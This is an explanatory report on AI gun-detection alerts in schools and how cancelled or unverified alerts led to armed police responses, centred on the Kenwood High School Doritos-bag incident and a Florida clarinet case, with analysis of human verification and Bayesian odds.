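# Keeping cancelled and unverified AI alerts from triggering an armed police response

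## How an AI alert reaches armed police

An AI alert is a message from software that a sensor may have detected a threat, such as a gun on camera, a gunshot on a microphone or a wanted car on a road. Schools, hospitals, businesses and police forces use such software because they have far more cameras than people to watch them. Most alerts end when someone looks at a screen and finds nothing, but a few lead to armed officers being sent.

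Cameras that search for guns are the clearest case. Omnilert, a Virginia company, says more than 600 schools use its software, according to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). Its competitor ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that it has customers in 48 states (*A school locked down after AI flagged a gun*, 2025). But adoption is uneven. When a state agency surveyed Maryland's 24 school systems for the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), four were using such cameras and six were considering them.

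An alert is a prompt for someone to check whether a threat is real. Sometimes the object is a phone or a musical instrument, and an alert for a threat that was not there is called a *false positive*. The harm from a false positive depends on how people respond. At worst, it leads to a *tactical response*, in which officers go to confront a person they believe is armed and are ready to use force. The term covers patrol officers with guns drawn as well as specialist units. In October 2025, police handcuffed students at gunpoint at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, over an alert that reviewers had already cancelled.

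### Alerts, witness calls and panic buttons

Police were sending armed officers on the word of strangers long before AI alerts. When a witness calls 911, the call-taker can ask where they are standing and whether they saw the gun themselves. The witness may be mistaken or lying, but the answers still shape the response. A panic button conveys much less, perhaps only a location, but a person still pressed it, normally because something had frightened them.

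An AI alert begins when a program finds that part of an image resembles the guns in its training images. No person has claimed to see a gun until a reviewer looks at the image and judges that it shows one. If nobody reviews the image, police receive an alert that looks like a witness report even though no person has reported seeing a gun.

A harder example is a school principal who receives an alert by text message and telephones an officer. The principal has seen only what the software sent, possibly on a small screen. But the call sounds like the best sort of witness call, because a named, responsible adult is reporting a gun at a school.

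Other sensors raise the same difficulty. Street microphones pick up loud bangs, and software locates them and sorts gunfire from other noise. For indoor use, the Maryland Center for School Safety describes ceiling sensors that combine sound with infrared to recognise a shot or its muzzle flash. Number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, convert each plate to text and compare the text with a list of wanted vehicles. They can misread a character; *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) gives the letter O and the digit 0 as a typical confusion. Live facial recognition converts each passing face into a list of numbers and reports a match when that list is close enough to the list for someone on a watchlist. Schools also use software that scans what students write and store on school devices for signs of violence, self-harm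 or forbidden material. Students in Kansas sued their district in 2025 after one such tool flagged art projects as pornography, according to The Washington Post.

### From the camera to a confidence score

In gun detection, the sensor is usually an ordinary security camera installed before anyone bought the software. People decide in advance where to mount the cameras and which ones to connect, and these choices limit what the software can detect. A gun under a coat produces no alert, and neither does one too far from the cameras. The software missed the weapon because of distance at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old killed a classmate in January 2025.

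The video goes to a *detection model*, a program that has learned from many labelled pictures to draw a box around anything resembling a gun. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) explains why this is difficult: the gun fills a tiny part of the frame, a hand or body may hide some of it, the footage is often poor, and people hold similar objects at odd angles. To keep the model from confusing similar objects with guns, Dumitru and Spînu kept pictures of phones, wallets, banknotes and cards among their 14,336 images but left those objects unlabelled, so training penalised the model whenever it marked one as a weapon.

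The model gives each box a *confidence score*, usually between 0 and 1, and the software discards any box that scores below a set *threshold*. Dumitru and Spînu use 0.7 for weapons. Setting the threshold is a policing decision, because a lower one catches more guns but also flags more harmless objects, such as umbrellas. Vendors can set it low if people review the results. Tyndall Air Force Base in the US, which uses ZeroEyes, says that anything even remotely like a gun goes to a human reviewer.

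A high score does not confirm that there is a gun either. According to Matthews, the students' lawsuit over Kenwood alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90 percent. Such a number reflects how strongly the image matches what the model learned, not how often similar alerts turn out to involve a gun.

A detector can make a confident mistake on a single frame, so many systems wait for the object to persist across several. Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes software that finds a human body, searches near it for a firearm, and then follows both from frame to frame. Dumitru and Spînu measured how much waiting helps with fire and smoke detection. On 25 harmless video clips, their raw detector raised 13 false alarms and the version that waited raised one, but waiting also made it miss one real fire in 24. Waiting removes errors that appear only briefly. In their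 number-plate results, combining frames could not help where the software misread a plate in nearly every frame. A shiny bag that someone holds at the same angle for several seconds can produce the same kind of persistent error.

Up to this point nobody has looked at the picture. The threshold and the waiting period can stop an alert, and no person can.

### The people who look at the picture

The first person to see the image is often an employee of the vendor. At ZeroEyes, whose reviewers are military veterans and former police officers, the image appears with a green box around the suspected gun. The reviewer enlarges it, then either presses a button marked "dispatch" or records a false positive. The company says that enlarging and checking the image can take under a second. Omnilert provides more information: the full frame, a close-up, the camera's name and location, and a short clip.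 A vendor's reviewer can stop an alert entirely, and Omnilert's monitoring removed 96 percent of what the software flagged in Baltimore County, according to a state inspector general whose findings Matthews reports. However, a reviewer in another state is unlikely to know whether the school is holding a dress-up day.

Not every customer has this layer. The Maryland Center for School Safety says a human should check every alert because no system is fully accurate, but it found that some vendors sell their review as an optional extra. Omnilert customers can use Omnilert's reviewers, their own staff or another company, and can have alerts sent to their security control room "verified or unverified". Two schools with the same product may therefore have quite different numbers of people between the camera and the police.

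*Verification* means that an authorised person has looked at the evidence and judged that it shows the threat the alert reports. A head of security who approves an alert without opening the image has not verified it, and neither has a teacher who studies the image but has no authority to decide.

The alert then goes to a site or district reviewer, who works for the school system, hospital or business. In Baltimore County, these reviewers are staff of the district's Department of School Safety. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), they either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it, after which nobody should take further action. A *cancellation* is a decision by an authorised reviewer that an alert must not be acted on. An *override* is a later decision by anyone to act on it anyway. Unlike the vendor's reviewers,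 local reviewers know the building and can telephone somebody inside it.

The district also sends copies of alerts and cancellations to administrators and other staff. Such a copy is called an *awareness-only notice*, because its recipient is meant to know of the alert but not act on it. The Baltimore Banner, citing the inspector general's findings, reported that fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The Maryland Center for School Safety describes multiple recipients as a form of redundancy. That is sensible when the gun is real, since one person may be asleep or in a meeting, but when the alert is a false positive, each extra recipient is another person who could call the police.

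*Escalation* is any step that puts an alert before someone who can send police, or that strengthens the police response. Under Baltimore County's procedure, a district reviewer checks the alert before it is escalated. By contrast, when ZeroEyes's reviewer presses "dispatch", the alert goes simultaneously to local staff, the local police and the *school resource officer* (SRO), a police officer assigned to the school. It can also go straight to the 911 centre through RapidSOS, a service that carries data from private systems to emergency call centres. IntelliSee, another vendor, offers similar human review and a RapidSOS link.

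Alerting the police and the people who know the building simultaneously saves time when the gun is real, and it avoids relying on someone who might fail to pass the warning on. But the people who know the building can then correct a mistaken alert only after the police have received it.

### The dispatch centre and the officers

The *dispatch centre*, often called a 911 centre or public safety answering point (PSAP) in the United States, takes emergency calls and sends officers. A dispatcher sets the incident's priority and records it in *computer-aided dispatch* (CAD), the software that holds calls, assigns units and keeps times. If the alert arrives by telephone, the dispatcher has only the caller's words; if it arrives as data, there may be an image. Either way, the dispatcher can ask who has looked at the picture, lower the priority, or correct what the officers have heard. A *source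 label* is a field in the dispatch record for recording that the call began with an AI alert, who reviewed the alert and what its status is. Without this label, an alert and an eyewitness report can look identical on the screen.

A dispatch centre can correct a false alert, but the correction may come after armed police have entered the building, as it did at a Florida school in December 2025. ZeroEyes sent police an image from Lawton Chiles Middle School of a figure in camouflage holding what looked like a rifle. The school locked down, and an officer began searching classrooms for a gunman. Meanwhile, dispatchers took a second look and told the officer that the weapon was probably a band instrument, according to the police report that WKMG News 6 obtained for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025). The officer received the correction before he reached the student, who was holding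 a clarinet and wearing a costume for a themed day.

Some alerts reach police by a different route. At Kenwood, the principal told the school resource officer, who telephoned the local precinct because it was after hours, so the precinct did not get the report from the alert system. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a related finding by the inspector general that the school district loses control over the alert notifications once police are involved, which means the people best placed to withdraw an alert may no longer control where it goes.

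The responding officers come last. They know only what the dispatcher told them and what they can see at the scene. They can still slow down, watch from a distance or ask to see the image, but they have already been sent to find a gun.

### Unverified alerts and cancelled alerts

A bad alert gets through all these people either because nobody checked it properly or because somebody cancelled it and the cancellation did not reach the people acting on the alert.

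An *unverified* alert is one that no authorised person has confirmed. Sometimes no one has looked at it, but a reviewer may also have looked and passed it on without confirming it. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that a reviewer who hears that the computer has found a gun, and that seconds matter, "is going to err on the side of saying it's a weapon". Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, largely accepts this but does not see it as a fault. He denies that sending police to the clarinet was an error, and says that school and police leaders want the alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". That may be defensible as a rule for passing on a warning, but it is a poor description of verification, because a reviewer who forwards an image in case it shows a gun has not judged that it does.

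A *cancelled* alert is different because an authorised person has reviewed it and decided against action. Anyone who later acts on it without an override is acting against that decision. Better cameras and more observant reviewers would reduce the number of such alerts, but they would not help when a cancellation goes unread. Preventing that requires a message that reaches everyone who received the original alert, including people who got it second-hand.

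The same alert can be unverified at first and cancelled later. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, written for the students' side, alleges that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error at Kenwood and forwarded the alert, and that school and police officials cancelled it within two minutes. The principal then passed on a screenshot. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review. Even if that is right, it addresses only the complaint about the first two minutes, not the screenshot sent after the cancellation.

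Either failure is so dangerous because the officer is holding a gun. Officers who expect a shooter have very little time to interpret a movement, and the person in front of them doesn't know about the alert and may reach for a phone or run. At Kenwood, the safety of four frightened teenagers depended on how they happened to react. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts from the lawsuit that an officer told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem".

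Less than three weeks after Kenwood, an alert at Parkville High School in the same county led police to search the building and staff to move students, but no weapon was found, according to the AI Incident Database. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns that repeated false alarms can also cause "alarm fatigue", which may lead people to respond badly to a real one.

The best argument for sending police before anyone is certain is that delay can also kill if the gun is real. This argument is strong when nobody has reviewed the alert, but much weaker once a reviewer has cancelled it, because the only reason left to send officers is a belief that the reviewer was wrong. Someone should have to state that belief openly, as an override, before the police set out.

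## The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

The principal who reported the alert on 20 October 2025 did not know that reviewers had cancelled it, according to the school district. The officers who arrived about seventeen minutes after the cancellation had not seen it either, so nobody at Kenwood decided to override it. The school district has published times for the main events, police have released body-camera footage, a state inspector general has investigated, and four students have sued. The resulting accounts give the same order of events but differ on several details.

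### 7:04 to 7:06 p.m.: alert and cancellation

On a Monday evening, four football players, including sixteen-year-old Taki Allen, were waiting by the picnic tables in front of the school for a ride home after practice. Their coach had given each of them a bag of Doritos, according to the complaint that Simpson summarises. The software was searching the school's camera feeds, as it had at all 165 of the district's schools since spring 2024. Baltimore County Public Schools puts the number of cameras at over 7,000, while The Baltimore Banner reports 9,500, citing the inspector general. The difference may reflect cameras added later or another way of counting.

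Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image first. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the image "closely resembled a gun being held", so the team "verified and forwarded" it within seconds, along with a short video and the camera's location (Griffin, 2025). The alert went out at 7:04. The spokesman used the word "verified" even though the district's procedure reserved that judgment for its own staff.

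The inspector general found that the software reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which held an item near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews reports that the item's reflective surface also contributed. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the chip bag and the way Allen held it, and maintained that the object in the picture still looks like a gun to most people who know that it isn't one. Allen, who saw the picture that night, told Griffin that it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge whether its reviewers' mistake was understandable or careless.

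Three people reviewed the alert at 7:05 and 7:06 and cancelled it. Two worked for the school district, one as executive director of school safety and the other as a school safety manager. The third was the Maryland Safe Schools facilitator at the Baltimore County Police Department, apparently the person described as a police sergeant in the students' complaint. So by 7:06 a member of the police department had looked at the picture and agreed that it showed no gun.

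The students allege that the system then sent a second text message with the cancellation. Omnilert goes further in its reply to the lawsuit, saying that "everyone who received it was notified," as quoted in WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). If that is right, the cancellation also went to all ten police recipients of the alert, but not to anyone who heard of the alert from somebody else.

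### 7:17 p.m.: the principal and the resource officer

Eleven minutes later, the principal, who had received the alert as an awareness-only notice, reported it to the school resource officer.

The Banner's account of the inspector general's report explains how the principal could have missed the cancellation. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators concluded that someone who does this on a phone may miss the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, and speaking with police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

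The principal's attempt to contact safety staff deserves more attention than it has had, because they were the right people to ask. It is unclear whether the principal tried them before or after contacting the resource officer. If it was before, the principal had a doubt, could not get an answer, and went to the police instead.

The phone display does not explain everything either. By 7:17 the alert was thirteen minutes old, and a gunman could have walked a long way in that time. But the picture in a text message looks the same at 7:17 as it did at 7:04, so someone opening it late can easily react as if the scene were happening now.

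The complaint describes a more serious lapse. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report of the complaint, the students allege that the principal never acknowledged the cancellation. They allege that she or he took a screenshot of the footage more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to police. The district's timeline does not mention a screenshot, but the two versions are compatible. If the allegation is true, it would help explain the resource officer's part as well, because a screenshot has no link to the alert and could not have shown the officer that the alert's status had changed.

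The resource officer then called the local precinct, because it was after school hours. The district does not say when the officer called, but it must have been between 7:17 and 7:23. A week later, Public Justice (2025), a civil rights group, stressed in a statement that the safety department had followed protocol by not contacting police, and that the principal had gone to the resource officer independently.

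The officers set out in response to what the district's timeline calls "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". A dispatcher might summarise a call from a frightened neighbour the same way. The phrase omits that the report came from a camera, that nobody at the school had claimed to see a gun, and that three reviewers had looked and found none. The description became more definite on its way to the officers, even though each person who passed the alert on may have been honest.

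### 7:23 p.m.: what the officers did and said

The first officer arrived at 7:23, in response to a picture that the district's reviewers had rejected. According to the complaint, at least six police cruisers and eight officers came, and several of the officers had their guns drawn. But Allen told WMAR that there were "like eight cop cars", and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, told Griffin there were eight guns.

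WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes officers ordering several people to the ground, then handcuffing and searching Allen. Allen said they also bent him over the hood of a police car and afterwards sat him on the curb. He later told reporters he had been thinking, "am I gonna die or are they gonna kill me".

Accounts differ about how officers treated the other three students. The Baltimore Banner, describing the footage, reported that officers detained the whole group and searched one of them. The students allege that officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their backpacks. The difference matters to the lawsuit because the alert concerned an object in one student's hand, and the other three were standing near him.

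The officers found no gun. According to PC Gamer, about three minutes after detaining the students they noticed a blue Doritos bag in a bin and worked out what had happened. Allen instead remembers putting the empty bag in his pocket, and says it was all that the police found.

WMAR-2 News reports that the officers then huddled over the picture and that several concluded it looked more like a bag than a weapon. They removed Allen's handcuffs, showed him the image and thanked him for cooperating. In the footage, an officer tells the students about the cameras. The complaint attributes other remarks to officers at the scene, including "It's the Omnilert", "AI is not the best" and "stupid AI cameras". Another officer allegedly told the students that their being "cool about it" made things easier for the police.

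After looking at the picture for a few moments, the officers reached the same conclusion the reviewers had reached at 7:06. It was easier for the officers because they had already searched the students and were looking for an innocent explanation. Still, the picture was the only evidence of a gun that anyone ever had. If an officer had it on the way to the school, he or she could have studied it before anyone drew a weapon. If the officers received it only afterwards, the police had sent them to confront a reportedly armed person without showing it to them.

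Baltimore County Police said that the officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". This has some force as a defence of the individual officers, who had heard that there was a person with a weapon at a school and could not have known that the alert had been cancelled. It is a much weaker defence of the department, because one of the three people who cancelled the alert worked there, so the department had better information than it gave its officers.

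### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education sent its report to the county's superintendent of schools in November 2025. The office had received several complaints, some alleging that the district was running an ineffective system and others that the software violated students' civil rights by singling out disadvantaged students and students of colour.

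The investigators' most important finding, reported by Matthews, was that weaknesses in procedure allowed staff to pass cancelled alerts to police as possible active threats. The district had delegated the decision on each alert to its Department of School Safety, but nothing prevented the other recipients from acting on the alert themselves. Anyone with the picture and a police officer's telephone number could restart a response that the department had stopped. The department therefore had authority over what happened inside the Omnilert system but very little outside it. The district's timeline illustrates this limit when it accurately records that "no further action was taken in the Omnilert system" after the cancellation.

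District staff told the investigators that administrators, principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before the alert system went live, but nobody produced attendance logs, so the investigators could not confirm this. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the system and had given no individual training. It is therefore hard to know whether anyone had explained to the principal that the alerts were for awareness only.

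The district's own statements suggest that the rule was not well understood. Two days after the incident, Griffin reported that, according to a district spokesperson, the principal did not know about the cancellation and so had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. By 28 October, the district was describing the notices to administrators as being for awareness only. If the spokesperson could believe that calling the officer was the correct procedure, a principal looking at a picture of an apparent gun could easily have believed it too.

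The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias" when it flagged Allen, who is Black, reasoning that it does not consider race or gender and responds only to a moving object. The district had similarly said earlier that all alerts are based on objects, not individuals.

Allen's family does not accept this. Davis told WMAR that a white woman sitting on the school grounds with her dog would not set off a false alarm, but a Black person doing the same would. He told The Baltimore Banner that he distrusts the technology when it is used on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and he asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white.

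The inspector general's reasoning covers only part of this. Software that never receives a person's race as an input can still make more mistakes with one group than another, for instance if its training images contained few dark-skinned hands holding harmless objects, or if it handles the contrast between dark skin and a shiny object badly. To find out, someone would have to compare how often the software wrongly flags people of different skin tones in similar conditions. One false alert can't show whether the software is biased, so Davis's claim also remains unproven. His question about the principal concerns a human decision, so no finding about the software could answer it.

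The inspector general made three main recommendations:

- The district's safety department should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- The district should hold biannual training on the alert procedures for its executive staff and the police department.

Another Maryland district had already done something close to the first of these. Charles County Public Schools installed Omnilert in the same year as Baltimore County, but it sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety, Jason Stoddard, told Griffin. His team reviews each alert before involving police. It can send a principal a picture of the student and ask who it is, so the principal can help without having to decide whether there is a gun. Stoddard said his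 district had had no false positives, but he also mentioned calling parents about toy weapons, so his definition may be narrower than the one used here. Baltimore County's spokesperson would not compare the two procedures but noted that her district has far more students.

The three recommendations would make a repeat less likely, especially the one about the app, if the app shows an alert's current status wherever the user zooms. But they mainly cover people who receive alerts directly. The precinct at Kenwood heard about the alert by telephone, and none of the recommendations would require a precinct told that way to ask whether the alert was still active.

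### The lawsuit and the replies

On 17 November 2026 the four students, some of whom have since left the school, filed *Allen, et al. v. Omnilert, et al.* in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students with two law firms, lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. No court has yet assessed the allegations.

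The students accuse the police of an unlawful stop and search, in violation of the Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution and of Maryland's Declaration of Rights. They allege that school officials had no adequate procedures to keep false alerts from causing an armed response. They accuse Omnilert of negligence, partly because, before the alert was cancelled, the company's software allegedly gave the chip bag a 90 percent probability of being a gun and its reviewers allegedly failed to notice the mistake.

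The students also use Omnilert's marketing against it, saying the company promised "reliable 24x7 monitoring" and software able to tell guns from phones, hand tools and other everyday objects. They add, citing the inspector general, that more than 99 percent of the alerts in the district were false positives. That goes further than the inspector general's finding, which was that fewer than one percent of the alerts forwarded to the district required notifying police. Matthews points out that some of the other alerts involved replica guns or objects worth a second look.

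Not everything in the complaint is equally contested. The early cancellation, the principal's contact with the resource officer and the armed response all appear in the district's own timeline, and the footage shows officers detaining the students. The allegations that still depend on the complaint are more specific:

- the 90 percent score
- the screenshot, and its journey from the principal to the resource officer to the police
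- the principal's failure to acknowledge the second text message
- the handcuffing and searching of all four students
- several of the officers' remarks

The students want compensatory and punitive damages. They also want the court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert's gun detection, or anything comparable, until they have adequate training and adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. The ban matters more for other students because, according to the complaint, the system is still running at Kenwood.

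The complaint alleges that the handcuffs left red marks on the students' wrists for hours. A month after the incident, Davis told the Banner that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting. Lon Engel, one of the students' lawyers, says that all four have flashbacks and nightmares and react when they see police.

In its reply to the lawsuit, Omnilert said that what the students went through "should not have happened" and that it was "truly sorry" for their fear. But it defends its system, saying that it sends anything that could be a firearm to people for review because missing a real gun would be the worst possible outcome. The company believes the quick cancellation shows why human review matters.

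Omnilert's statement has some merit, since human review did work at Kenwood, in about two minutes. But Omnilert also designed the messages that told people the result, and the inspector general found that someone viewing them on a phone could overlook a cancellation. The statement claims only that the notice was sent to everyone, which does not ensure that everyone read it.

The district has declined to discuss the lawsuit. At the time of the incident, its superintendent defended the program much as Omnilert had, saying it "did what it was supposed to do".

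### What the district changed

Within days, a county councilman, Julian Jones, called for a review. Jones, a former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points". The following week he commended the schools and the police for their response. He said officials had shown him cases in which the system captured information that helped prevent bad outcomes, though their joint statement described none of them.

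In that statement, on 28 October, the district promised to add reminders about Omnilert notices to its annual safety training. It also told administrators to take any concern about an alert directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police department promised to remind resource officers of the procedures for after-hours incidents. When the inspector general reported in November, the district said it would adopt the recommendations and had already retrained all administrators that month, together with its police partners.

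The district said that the inspector general's report "affirms" the findings of the district's internal review. The report does affirm the timeline. But in October the district had talked about making sure staff understood and followed established protocols, while the inspector general found weaknesses in the protocols themselves.

The instruction to contact the executive director is the most useful change, because that official was one of the three who had cancelled the Kenwood alert and could have told the principal so. But it depends on someone answering in the evening, and the principal apparently tried to reach safety staff that night and got no answer in time. Most of the other changes are training and reminders, which help only if people remember them under stress, perhaps a year later, when looking at a picture of what seems to be a gun.

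### Where one check would have stopped the response

Engel said that there were "so many connections that could have taken place" that evening. In order, they were these:

1. At 7:04, Omnilert's reviewers could have rejected the picture, as the district's reviewers did minutes later. This is the least certain point, because the company still thinks the resemblance was strong.
2. At 7:17, the principal could have looked for a later message about the alert, or waited for an answer from the safety department before contacting anyone else.
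3. The resource officer could have asked the safety department whether the alert was still active before calling the precinct. The officer could also have asked the police department's own facilitator, who had helped to cancel it.
4. The precinct could have asked who had seen the weapon. The accurate answer was that nobody had, and that the evidence was a camera image at least thirteen minutes old.
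5. Before 7:23, the precinct could have told the safety department that officers were on their way. Any of the three reviewers could then have asked for their recall.
6. On arrival, the officers could have kept their distance and studied the picture first. By then it was too late to prevent the dispatch, but several of them thought it looked like a bag once they examined it, and they might have thought so before they handcuffed anyone.

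## When an alert counts as verified

An alert is verified when an authorised person judges that the evidence shows the reported threat. A 90 percent confidence score therefore cannot verify an alert, and neither can delivery to fifteen phones, since a message can arrive without anyone opening the picture. A vendor's reviewer who forwards an image has looked at it, but may mean "this is a gun" or only "someone else should see this", and the police can't tell which from the image alone.

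Reviewers have to judge whether there is a threat, not just whether the object is a gun. After a student opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, Omnilert's software flagged the guns that police officers had drawn in response, according to the company's statement in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*. The guns were real, but a reviewer who recognised the officers would have been right to reject the alerts.

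A reviewer can verify an alert and still be wrong. If a reviewer studies a clip and mistakes a good replica for a rifle, the alert is verified but is still a false positive. Officers can take "verified" to mean that a particular person with authority has examined the evidence and believes there is a threat, and they can ask that person why.

The reviewer also doesn't have to be certain, because security footage seldom allows that. But a reviewer who can't rule out a gun has not verified the alert, and a good procedure lets that reviewer answer "cannot tell". Baltimore County's staff can only cancel or validate an alert, so a reviewer who has doubts but still wants an officer to look apparently has to validate it, and the police never hear about the doubts.

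### "A human was in the loop"

When an alert turns out to be wrong, vendors often point out that a person reviewed it. ZeroEyes did so after its system flagged a clarinet at a Florida school as a rifle. To show that an alert was verified, however, this argument needs several premises:

1. A person received the alert before anyone acted on it.
2. That person looked at the evidence.
3. The evidence was good enough to tell a threat from harmless things that resemble one.
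4. The person had the authority to reject the alert and was free to use it.
5. The person judged that the evidence showed a threat.
6. Therefore, the alert was verified.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "a human was in the loop" may mean only that a person received the alert. The Kenwood principal also received an alert, but the terms gave principals no authority to decide.

Paid reviewers normally do look at the images, though some see much more than others. ZeroEyes's reviewers may take under a second, whereas those at VOLT AI, a Maryland company, watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment, according to Igbonoba (2025), in *AI in School Security*. A second is long enough to recognise a rifle in a clear picture, but not to find out that the person holding it took it from a music case.

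Some sensors produce no image for a reviewer to check. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tried out Wi-AI, a system that uses no cameras and detects concealed weapons from the way people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and that the school switched it off. The superintendent, Mark Holtzman, had hoped for 95 percent accuracy and said it was "not near 95%". CurvePoint, the company behind it, blamed "environmental challenges" and described the school as a test site, not an operational deployment, so the trial is weak evidence of how well a finished product would work. But even with a finished product, reviewers could not see a weapon by looking at the Wi-Fi signals. To verify such an alert, someone has to find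 other evidence, such as a camera view or the contents of the bag.

The premise that reviewers are free to reject alerts is harder to assess from outside. A vendor's reviewer who rejects an alert about a real gun may contribute to a death and ruin the company, while forwarding an alert about a harmless object brings the vendor, at worst, some bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. Reviewers therefore have strong reasons to avoid rejecting alerts, even when they have the authority to do so.

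### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

It is unclear whether the reviewer in the clarinet case of December 2025 judged that there was a threat. The student wore camouflage and a tactical vest, and he held the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle", according to the police report quoted by WKMG News 6. Sam Alaimo of ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that the student appeared to be aiming it at a door and strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad".

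The student had come to school as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. Kylee Ciullo, a parent, complained to WKMG News 6 that the school's message to families had left out the costume, so people were joking about the mistake. She has a point that the costume makes the mistake easier to understand. To a reviewer who didn't know about the dress-up day, the vest made a rifle more likely, but someone in the school office would have recognized it as part of a costume and thought a rifle less likely.

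The Post reports that dispatchers discovered the mistake by looking more closely at the image ZeroEyes had sent, but WKMG News 6 reports that they did so through a further review of the school's security cameras. If they used the same image, it was good enough to show an instrument, and the vendor's reviewer misread it. If they needed other footage, the reviewer had too little evidence and should have looked for more.

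Alaimo's defence is that it "was better to dispatch [police] than not dispatch". That could be true even if nobody believed the object was a rifle. Sending someone makes sense when the odds of a real gun are greater than the ratio of the harm a needless response would cause to the harm a response would prevent. If the harm prevented is a thousand times greater, odds of one to a thousand are enough, whether or not anyone has verified the alert. But the harm of a needless response depends on how the officers respond, because an officer who expects a rifleman can do far more harm to a child with a clarinet than one who knows the picture is doubtful.

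### What the Baltimore County figures imply

Very few of the software's flags are real threats. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's monitoring system filtered out 96 percent of the flags, and fewer than one percent of the remaining alerts required police. At those rates, 10,000 flags would produce about 400 alerts, fewer than four of which would require police.

This calculation assumes that both percentages describe the same flags over the same period, although Matthews gives dates only for the second (November 2023 to November 2025). It also assumes that each flag that passes the filter becomes one alert. If one person walking past five cameras produces five flags but a single alert, the totals change. The "monitoring system" may also include automatic filters, in which case human reviewers account for only part of the 96 percent.

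The figures don't measure how often the software was wrong, because an alert can need no police for several reasons. The software may have mistaken an umbrella for a gun, or correctly recognised a gun's shape in a harmless object. Igbonoba reports that the Robinson school district in Texas, a VOLT customer, received alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard's rifle. These count as false positives here because there was no threat, although a camera could hardly tell a replica rifle from a real one. There may also have been a real problem that staff could handle themselves, such as a student frightening others with a toy pistol, in which case the alert would not be a false positive.

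The figures also don't show how many guns were missed. An alert that staff wrongly dismissed counts among those that needed no police, and a gun that the software never flagged isn't counted at all.

Vendors' own numbers can be even harder to use. ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. Without also knowing how many of its alerts were for objects that weren't weapons, nobody can work out how likely an alert is to be right.

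A target such as Hempfield's 95 percent needs similar care. If it means that the system classifies 95 of every 100 students correctly, and 1,000 students arrive each morning, the system would make about 50 mistakes a morning. Because hardly any students carry weapons, almost all of those mistakes would be false alarms, and a system that never raised an alarm would have a higher accuracy score.

### How much a reviewer's "yes" is worth

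Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of seeing the evidence if the threat is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if there is no threat. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of one and doesn't change the probability that the threat is real.

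Suppose that four of the 10,000 flags in the Baltimore County example are real threats, and that the vendor's reviewers pass all four. Before review, the odds that a given flag is real are 4 to 9,996, or about 1 to 2,500. The reviewers also pass 396 of the 9,996 harmless flags, or about 4 percent. A real threat is therefore about 25 times as likely to pass review as a harmless object, and the odds that a passed alert is real rise to 4 to 396. Although the reviewers have done their job well, 99 of every 100 alerts they pass are harmless.

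A second, equally accurate reviewer whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's would multiply the odds by 25 again. Four of the roughly 20 remaining alerts would then be real threats, or about 20 percent.

But if both reviewers see the same cropped frame, their mistakes are related. A picture in which a clarinet looks like a rifle barrel will probably mislead them both. Suppose the second reviewer also passes 90 percent of the harmless pictures that misled the first. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, so the second approval only moves the odds from 1:99 to about 1:89. Telephoning the school office adds much more, because whoever answers may know something that the picture doesn't show.

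Baltimore County's experience shows that a second review can achieve a great deal. The district's staff rejected more than 99 percent of the alerts that the vendor had passed, and at Kenwood they took less than two minutes to cancel an alert that Omnilert's reviewers had forwarded. This may be partly because the district's staff know the schools and can recognise a drill rifle or a sports bag. They also seem to judge whether the police need to come, while the vendor judges whether an object could be a gun. A second reviewer with the same picture, knowledge and instructions as the first has neither advantage.

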